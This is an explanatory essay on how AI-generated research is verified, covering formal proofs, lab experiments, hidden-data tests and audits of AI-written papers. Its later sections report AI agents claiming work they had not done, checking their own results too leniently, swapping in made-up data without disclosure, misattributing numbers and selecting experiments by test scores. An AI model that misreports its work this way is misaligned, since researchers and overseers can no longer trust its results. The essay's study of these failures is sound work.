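On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. A sign error is the kind of error Lean's kernel catches.

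Lean code beside a paper does not always prove what the paper claims. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, checked that all the Lean proofs in the release were internally consistent, but admits that he understood none of them. His check could not have revealed that a proof was only of a corollary. In mid-November, many of the papers still lacked a systematic comparison between their statements and their code.

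*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The same 372 would be 93% of 400 problems and less than 1% of 40,000, so without the number attempted, a reader cannot tell a strong solver from a weak one that tried many more problems. A mathematician considering the model for her own problem might start from a chance of about one in eleven, and adjust it if her problem is unlike the ones OpenAI chose.

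The 9% includes both full solutions and partial progress, so the share of problems solved outright is lower. There are nearly two manuscripts for each problem advanced, so dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems attempted, which gives 18%, overstates the share of problems advanced. A stricter count would include only the roughly 250 results whose code states the main theorem. If each belongs to a different problem, they cover 6% of the problems attempted.

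### Whose ideas they were

A kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is new. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with any account of how the developers had checked for novelty. Novelty is easy to establish when a system solves a famous open problem, because the field knows that nobody had solved it before, but this doesn't show where the ideas in the solution came from.

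On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It shows that the theory's pure form is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

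A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Lean code shows which theorems a proof depends on, but not who devised its strategy, and it compiles with or without acknowledgements, so only people who knew the earlier work could see what was missing. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe a similar debate over credit after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

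### Whether anyone understands them

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, made the harshest criticism of this work on the podcast Hard Fork in November 2026. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports his argument that the models produce answers without understanding and cannot explain their own proofs. He said the resulting papers sometimes solve open problems, but often lead to no new directions and cite earlier work sloppily. In his view, the companies treat the proofs as a by-product of training and do "some minimal cleanup".

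In the same interview, Tao called AI "a wonderful tool", and a profile in June had described him as an evangelist for AI in mathematics (Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026). His complaint rests on the view that the goal of mathematics is understanding. Cohn (2026) sets out that view in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that answers can be useful, but people who lack understanding cannot even work out which questions to ask.

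The Riemann proof seemed to confirm Tao's view. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. Buzzard, whose community had just certified the result, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians can come to understand a proof after a computer has checked it. They can study the argument without wondering whether it holds, and they can use the theorem at once. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers whose answers are certain only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. A checked proof of the hypothesis would make those answers certain, even if no one could explain why it is true.

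People also began explaining the proof quickly. Anthropic staff and others produced the 76,000-line version within five days, and their work went beyond minimal cleanup. Rubinstein used three companies' AI models to write a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide is far from finished. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, and it relies on the Lean code for the parts it does not yet explain.

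This reply is a better answer to the charge that such proofs are worthless than to the complaint about the companies. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao himself had argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about "proof digestion", meaning exposition, refereeing and finding a result's right proof. He and his critics can agree that this work is worth doing, but they still disagree about who should do it. A company can release hundreds of papers in a day, and digesting even one may take a specialist months. Few of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will attract as much attention as the Riemann proof did.

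Formalising more of mathematics would not solve this by itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect great benefits from a coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### Proofs about software

Tao also worried about a future in which systems such as air traffic control run on mathematics that nobody understands. For software, proofs can offer some reassurance even without that understanding, because a user may not care why a program never crashes.

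Such proofs used to take too much work for most programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic (October 2026) describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

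Some of the guarantees have limits. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If that size were 64 bytes, the proof would cover about 10^154 inputs of that length alone, far more than ordinary testing could try. It would not cover a 65-byte input, however, and memory errors often come from inputs longer than the programmer expected. To remove the limit, a proof has to cover every size, for example by showing that if the program is safe at one size, it is also safe at the next.

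The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and to the test programs that Claude's proofs are about, which may not use the library as a real application would. A proof may even concern a different program from the one people run. According to the Lean website, Amazon's cloud division verifies Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, by writing a model of it in Lean and proving security properties of the model. Engineers then test the production code, which the proof doesn't cover, by running it and the model on the same inputs and comparing the results.

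## Laboratory experiments and unseen data as checks

Checking a claim about nature, such as how yeast cells respond to caffeine, requires an experiment, because no proof can establish it. The outcome depends on the living cells, the instruments, and the people or software that interpret the readings.

Suppose an AI system proposes that arginine, an amino acid, makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Before the experiment, the researchers write down what they expect, because almost any result can be made to look like a success afterwards. They then grow yeast with arginine, with caffeine, with both and with neither. As a control, they also grow some with caffeine and a different amino acid. If that yeast grows just as poorly, the effect is not specific to arginine. They repeat each condition in several wells, because even identical yeast grows slightly differently from well to well. The measurement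 must also be able to refute the hypothesis, so it has to detect growth that is higher than predicted as well as lower. Finally, another laboratory repeats the work with its own yeast and chemicals.

A laboratory experiment takes much longer than running a program, and its result is less certain. A program usually gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, but experimental measurements vary, so researchers use a statistical test to estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference between groups. Cells may also respond to something nobody measured.

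### The Chalmers yeast experiments

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an "AI scientist" built on Eve, a robot that had earlier screened drugs against malaria. The university's article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), says the system makes discoveries "with minimal human intervention". The study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), gives enough detail to check that claim.

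Two programs, rather than a language model, generated the hypotheses. The first searched a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, such as groups of strains that tolerate lithium poorly. The second linked these patterns to the amounts of amino acids inside 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, ranked by the strength of the link. One was that cells containing more glutamate are less resistant to the chemical spermine.

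Language models designed the experiments. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote several plans for each hypothesis, and a second agent picked the best. After a person checked the plan for safety, a third agent turned it into instructions for the machines. Robots filled the wells of a plate with yeast, nutrients and a stressor such as caffeine. Eve grew the yeast for 20 hours and tracked its growth by measuring how cloudy the wells became. Other machines then stopped the cells' chemistry with methanol at −80 °C, and a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside them. This tested whether an added amino acid had built up in the cells, as assumed in the hypothesis.

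To analyse the growth data, the software fitted a formula to each experiment. Leaving out the term for the control, it is:

log(growth) = a + b·T + c·N + d·T·N

T is 1 if the yeast received the stressor and 0 if not, and N is the concentration of the added nutrient in millimolar (mM). The important number is d, which is zero if the stressor and the nutrient act independently.

Caffeine alone reduced yeast growth by 53.4%, and each mM of arginine alone reduced it by 2.5%. If the two acted independently, yeast with caffeine and 1 mM of arginine would grow to about 45% of the untreated level. The fitted interaction cut that by a further 19%, to about 37%. The control, 5 mM of the amino acid alanine, also made caffeine more harmful, by 32%. At the same dose, arginine's 19% per mM compounds to about 65%. Arginine therefore has an effect specific to it, but part of the damage may come from adding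 amino acids in general.

The team reports nine hypotheses. In the table below, "better" and "worse" refer to growth under stress after adding the nutrient.

| Nutrient and stressor | Predicted | Observed | Specific to this nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Worse | Worse | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Worse | Worse | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Worse | Better | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Better | Worse | No |
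| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Worse | Better | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Better | No clear effect | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Better | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Better | Better | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Worse | No clear effect | No |

(For glutamate and formic acid, the signs in the paper's own table contradict its text. The row above follows the text.)

Six of the nine showed a clear effect, and the system predicted the right direction in three of those six, which is no better than the average result of guessing. Six cases are too few to show that the system cannot predict directions, but they give no evidence that it can. The experiments themselves are more convincing. Lysine protected yeast against concentrated sugar, which is a finding about yeast even though the system had predicted harm.

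Only the arginine and caffeine hypothesis held at both steps, with arginine building up in the cells and growth then changing as predicted. Glutamate made spermine more harmful, but the amount of glutamate in the cells did not clearly rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that another substance, which the cells make from glutamate, causes the effect. An experiment that measured only growth would have appeared to confirm the whole glutamate and spermine hypothesis.

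The aminoadipate result came from a second round of experiments. In the first, glutamate had unexpectedly helped yeast survive formic acid, and the alanine control had helped far more. The software then looked for substances whose levels in the cells correlated with better growth, and aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock. Adding it improved growth under formic acid by 7% per mM relative to independent effects. The software had therefore used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment, something Ding and colleagues had not found in any language model system in their sample. However, the result is weaker than the one for arginine. The level of aminoadipate inside the cells moved opposite to the prediction. Aminoadipate and formic acid are also each highly toxic, and when one has already stopped most growth, the other can reduce it only slightly further,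 which can make the combination look protective.

People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed every plan for safety. They had also chosen the organism, the databases and the form a hypothesis could take. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limits. That seems fair for choosing and designing single experiments. Ross King, the senior author, told the university that human scientists "remain essential" for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

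Each condition had about ten repeats, which protects against a single anomalous well. But each hypothesis was tested on its own plate, so a badly mixed solution could have affected all the repeats in the same way. The team has published its data and code, so anyone can redo the analysis, but replicating the experiment would take another laboratory.

### The A-Lab dispute

Eve mainly measures how much yeast each well contains, which is simple because more yeast makes a well cloudier. Identifying a new material is harder, and in 2023 a dispute began over software that did this automatically.

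*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Its targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software drew on earlier literature to plan a recipe for each, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The software then analyzed the product and used the result to plan further attempts. The original abstract, still available in the literature index QxMD, reports "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" in 17 days.

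To identify a powder, the A-Lab used X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays, and the reflections reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle and n is a whole number. A crystal therefore produces a pattern of peaks at particular angles, and the software looks for the pattern that the target should produce.

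Two different materials can have almost the same X-ray diffraction pattern. The calculations had given every element its own positions in the crystal, but in a furnace, similar elements often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. The ordered crystal has the same strong peaks as the disordered one, plus some extra peaks that may be very faint. X-rays scatter from electrons, and chromium has 24 while iron has 26. In the simplest case, where equal numbers of the two atoms alternate and nothing else scatters, the extra peaks have (26 − 24)² / (26 + 24)² of the strength of the main ones, or 0.16%. Noise can easily hide a peak that small. Software that checks only whether the strong peaks match may therefore report a new ordered compound when the powder is a known disordered material.

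In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also argued that automated analysis of powder diffraction data was not yet reliable.

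The A-Lab team answered these concerns in an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) in Nature, which had published the original paper. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. The manual analysis confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The team also removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, which they had mistakenly included in the training data, and this appears to be why the number of reported successes fell from 41 to 40. If so, the success rate fell from 41 of 58 targets (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

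The A-Lab team conceded more on novelty, writing that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now ends in "accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials" where it used to say "novel materials". Most readers of the original would have understood "novel" as new to science, and that reading made the A-Lab famous.

Even after the correction, the A-Lab's result is respectable, since making 36 intended compounds in 17 days is fast. But the correction does not fully settle which materials the lab made, because the reanalysis used the same X-ray diffraction patterns that critics doubted could distinguish ordered compounds from disordered ones. Neutron diffraction could help with some of the powders, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, and chromium and iron scatter them very differently.

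The doubt here concerned how the software identified products from readings, not how the robots performed, although reviews cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) list handling solids among the recurring obstacles for self-driving laboratories. In a closed loop, a misidentification can also affect later experiments, because the software uses its identification of one product to plan the next attempt. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose the error, because the same software would misread the same pattern again.

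### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic introduced its own biology laboratory in the announcement *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*. The company wrote that Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had searched DNA data and found a system with properties "reminiscent of CRISPR", the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing.

The system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so only the pattern around it was new. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), one agent spotted the repeats by eye.

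Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with its technical report. The search took 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. It ran without human intervention and produced written reports for human reviewers. In the next phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", and people did all the laboratory work. The phrase "only high-level direction" therefore fits the search but not the whole study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

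Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm that the repeats exist, but their function is unknown. According to the technical report, its authors have not shown that the enzyme is active, and the comparison with CRISPR is based only on the layout of the DNA. One possible test would be to produce the enzyme in bacteria and look for DNA copied from the repeats, with a deliberately disabled version of the enzyme as the control.

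Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for this reason. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post in which one of them wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Anthropic's announcement points out that CRISPR also began as an unusual repeat that somebody noticed. This is only a partial reply, because most unusual repeats have not turned out to be another CRISPR. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read the report before its release, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said that it merited further investigation.

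Anthropic had stronger evidence for some of its earlier biology work. In August 2026, it reported that Claude had designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, succeeding on 14 of 15, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them. The test has a clear outcome because a protein either sticks to its target or doesn't. The number of designs tried still matters, since if one design in ten works, testing 30 gives a 96% chance of at least one success.

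### Who found it first

The enzyme claim also led to a dispute over priority. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published these findings, but it had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the conversations to train later models.

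Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, because a literature search cannot find unpublished work. The other two are harder to check because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and neither side has produced evidence that would settle the matter. Claude could also have found the pattern independently, since it and Mestre could both study the DNA sequences. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

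Even if Claude did find the pattern independently, people disagree on whether a machine can discover anything. Some philosophers hold that a discoverer needs capacities such as understanding or awareness of its own reasoning, which would rule out current AI systems. Duede and Friedman reject this view in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, arguing that discovery depends on successfully negotiating gaps in knowledge, whatever kind of mind does it. By that standard, Claude could get credit for noticing the pattern, though nobody has yet discovered what ART does.

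### Testing on hidden data

Mestre's suspicion reflects a general problem, which is that a system can appear to have worked out an answer that was in its training data. The A-Lab's Zn2Cr3FeO8 raises the same problem, because success with a compound from the training data is poor evidence of how the software performs on compounds outside that data.

Researchers usually check a system's claim by splitting the data and testing the claim on the part the system was not given. OpenScientist, a system described in Nature Medicine in November 2026, underwent this kind of test on a group of patients whose data it had not been given.

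Suppose a system searches the records of 1,000 patients for substances in the blood that predict who will respond to a drug. It tests 100 substances, none of which has any real connection with the response. At the usual threshold, each has a one in 20 chance of passing, so about five will look like discoveries. The researchers then test those five on another 1,000 patients whose records the system has not seen. Each again has a one in 20 chance of passing, so on average 0.25 false discoveries remain. A real connection would usually pass both tests if it were strong enough to detect in 1,000 patients.

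This works only if the system commits to its claims first. If it could test all 100 substances on the hidden patients, about five would pass there too. It would gain a similar advantage if it could submit claims one at a time and adjust each based on the last score. The data must also be split by patient. If one person's first visit is in the visible data and the second is in the hidden data, the system may do well by recognising the person. If the system uses a language model, the hidden data may also have appeared in a published paper in the model's training data.

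Hidden data can come from earlier experiments as well as from a planned split. The last hypothesis in the Chalmers table, that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid, came from the original database. Before running an experiment, the software searched its stored results and found that proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate experiment. Those measurements had not been used to form the hypothesis. They showed no loss of resistance, so the team could give the hypothesis a lower priority without growing any more yeast.

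Testing a prediction on unseen data costs almost nothing once the data exist, which is its main advantage over a new experiment. With patient data, however, the test can confirm a prediction without showing what causes the outcome. A substance in the blood might predict a poor response to a drug in every hospital only because the substance rises with age and older patients respond less well. Lowering it would then not help patients, and it would take a clinical trial to find that out.

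## Errors found in AI-written research

A research paper makes claims about the world, which laboratory experiments and unseen data can test. It also makes claims about the work behind it, such as how many experiments the researchers ran and with what settings, and these can be false even if the main finding is true. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds of claim in 135 papers written by AI agents. None met all the conditions that scientists had set, and 114 failed on integrity, usually because the paper did not match the code or the recorded results.

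### Fifteen research directions

When a system chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a bad idea or from bad work on a good one. To rule out bad ideas, Lee and colleagues used 15 ideas from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The ideas were follow-ups to the scientists' own papers, and all the work could be done on a computer. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published them, and they thought each would merit publication if done well. About half are open questions rather than attempts to beat an existing method. One is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

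Another task concerns SNAP, a formula that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings. The agent had to replace that description with one learned from data. The new version had to be at least as accurate as SNAP on the metal tantalum. The agent also had to test it on at least one other metal and measure how accuracy changed with the amount of training data.

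Nine agents attempted all 15 directions. Each received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. The agents had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a machine with eight powerful GPUs. If an agent stopped, a program restarted it up to five times with an instruction to check whether the work was complete.

The papers had to meet three conditions:

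- Integrity: the agent did the work it describes, and the numbers match the records.
- Completeness: the agent handed in everything the task required, including code and logs.
- Sufficiency: the research meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

Lee and colleagues split each condition into separate items, about 18 per paper for integrity. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times, and a paper passed an item if it passed in at least three rounds. To meet a condition, a paper had to pass every item. Lee and colleagues also report results under a more lenient rule that requires only 90%. The table gives the number of papers that met each condition under the strict rule, then under the lenient one.

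| Agent | Papers | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11, 13 | 1, 8 | 0, 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Five others | 75 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 135 papers met all three conditions under the lenient rule, but it was at most eight: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

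The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

To find out how such errors arise, Lee and colleagues read the trace logs, which are step-by-step records of the agents' actions, for 64 of the papers. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one of the settings. It then copied that program's list of experiments into a second program, meant to confirm that all the experiments had finished. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

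In 34 of the 64 cases, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper that honestly reported these shortcomings but still failed the scientist's standard. In 21 cases, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

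Spending more time did not clearly improve the papers. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 19.5 hours and did much worse. When different agents worked on the same problem, the slower ones tended to produce worse papers, but an agent's longer runs were no better or worse than its shorter ones.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Requiring a paper to pass all 18 integrity items greatly lowers the pass rates of the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the items. If its failures were independent, about 67% of its papers would pass all 18 (0.978^18), close to the actual 73%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of the items, which would give 16% by the same calculation, compared with an actual 27%. A low pass rate for these agents can therefore reflect only one or two faults per paper. The six weakest agents passed 54% to 67% of the items, so they failed six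 to eight in a typical paper, and none of their papers met the integrity condition even under the lenient rule.

The completeness condition depends heavily on record-keeping, and the judge found inadequate files or records for 128 of the 135 papers. The agents had to supply items that many good papers by people would lack, such as a time-stamped plan from before the evaluation and a separate log for each training run. Agents produced all the papers, so there is no human pass rate for comparison. Some of the targets in the sufficiency condition may be impossible to reach, because nobody had tried these directions before. Unreachable targets cannot explain all the failures, since the judge found missed scientific targets in only 83 papers and the other 52 failed for other reasons.

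A more serious concern is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote the highest-scoring papers, and language models can recognise and favour their own writing. In one of two tests of the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared their criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The benchmark's items covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists raised, and the judge agreed on 83% of those. On scientific quality and impact, the items covered 75% of the comments, and the judge agreed on 64% of those.

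This is good evidence that the judge can recognise a failed follow-up, but the scientists saw no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so their comments cannot show whether it favours its own papers. They also assessed the papers, not the code and logs that most of the integrity verdicts depend on. Because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, it shows little about how often the judge fails work that they would have accepted.

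In the second test, the judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded 52 papers four times each. It reached the same decision on integrity all four times for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same role. This higher consistency doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra's decisions were correct, since it could have repeated the same mistake.

The follow-up study *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as a second judge to regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. If Claude were equally lenient on all 135 papers, roughly 50 would pass instead of 21, so the number of passes depends on the judge, though most papers would fail either way.

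The regrading showed no sign that GPT-6 Astra favoured papers from its own company. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5% of the integrity items on papers by OpenAI's agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed 1.3%. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Relative to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, failing 8.1% of their items compared with GPT-6 Astra's 16.7%, but with so few papers this could be chance.

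Human graders were just as harsh in a smaller study. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but they made little progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) used an AI reviewer to assess 28 papers from five earlier systems, and the reviewer found weaknesses in the experiments of every paper. A reviewer that faults everything is of limited use, however, because its criticism does not separate good papers from bad ones.

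### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for explanations other than fabrication by the agent when a number in a paper contradicts the records. They searched the agents' files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. After they excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 reported results remained, of which 158 came from the experiment that the paper described and 53 did not.

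For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files as the result of something else. The researchers call this misattribution. These are some of their examples:

| What the agent reported | What the files contain |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its proposed method | 0.0453, the standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed quantum method | 0.99920, the result for the baseline |
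| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | 0.1437, the error of a different version |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | 1.57 seconds, the time one step took |

In the sample, 22% of the results were misattributed and another 3% did not appear in the files. The true share of unsupported numbers is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that a program had already traced to a source. After they corrected for this, misattribution accounted for 81% of the unsupported numbers.

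A misattributed number, unlike an invented one, comes from a real experiment, but it still misleads the reader. For example, if an agent reports the baseline's result as its own method's, the reader learns nothing about how well the new method works. Even the six numbers that appeared nowhere were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have copied a value from an earlier paper or calculated one without saving it.

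The 81% figure is weaker evidence against invention than it seems, because agents' files contain so many numbers that a plausible invented value would probably match one of them. The researchers could then have classed it as misattributed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values so that they were certainly wrong, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. The sources of the matching values are better evidence against invention. Only a few came from unrelated lines such as timers. The others came from places where a mix-up is easy, such as the baseline, another version of the model or a single run reported as an average.

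The judge's verdicts also suggest that careless reporting is more common than cheating. Papers failed 52% of the items on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, and 1% of those on hard-coded results, which an agent types in instead of computing. In typical failures, an agent reported training a model for 400 rounds when the logs showed 320, or repeating an experiment ten times when it had run only nine.

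A paper that meets the integrity condition may still contain many wrong numbers. The judge has only two or three items per paper for checking whether numbers can be traced, and the average paper contains about 150 numbers.

### Four controlled tests

Studying finished papers shows which errors occur but not what causes them. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues instead set up situations in which a system could make its results look better than they were. They tested two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers: Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, the newer version of Sakana AI's system.

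The task was invented so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted. One possible rule is that a row must contain exactly three triangles and have a red shape in fourth place. Each system must develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

**Choice of benchmark.** A system can make a method look good by testing it only on easy data. To test for this, Luo and colleagues offered a system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with random names and in shuffled order to hide which were easy. They asked it to choose four and, in half the runs, showed it the best existing score on each dataset.

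Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, regardless of which datasets they were. Among runs where it made a choice, it did this in 82% of those that showed existing scores and 80% of those that did not. A random choice of four datasets would match the first four only once in 4,845 tries on average. The AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly when it saw no scores, but when it saw them, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets. This preference for easy datasets is a bias, but not an obviously self-serving one, because the system chose before it had any results and a high existing score is harder to beat.

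To check whether the systems trained on the test examples, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of a random 20% or 30% of those examples. A program that had learned the true rule would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

They ran each system 20 times and found no case of this. Five runs of The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the limit, three of them with 100%, but this was because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. The finished papers did not always disclose the change, so a reader could have mistaken a perfect score on made-up data for a result on the real benchmark.

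**Misuse of metrics.** Researchers can also measure a result in several ways and report only the most favourable score. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then altered the test labels so that one measure would be lower than the other.

Both systems were arbitrary in which measures they reported, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that either favoured the measure that made its results look better. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but in many runs it ignored the instructions and used other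 measures.

**Selection after the fact.** The last test checked whether a system uses test scores to decide which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments from one project, ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Validation data are used to choose between methods, so that the test data can remain unused until the end. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment on the other two measures had the worst test score. This change should not affect which experiment a system chooses.

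Both systems failed. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the top experiment in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never chose the experiment that was worst on the training and validation data before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory chose the top experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, and the worst one in 1% before and 10% after.

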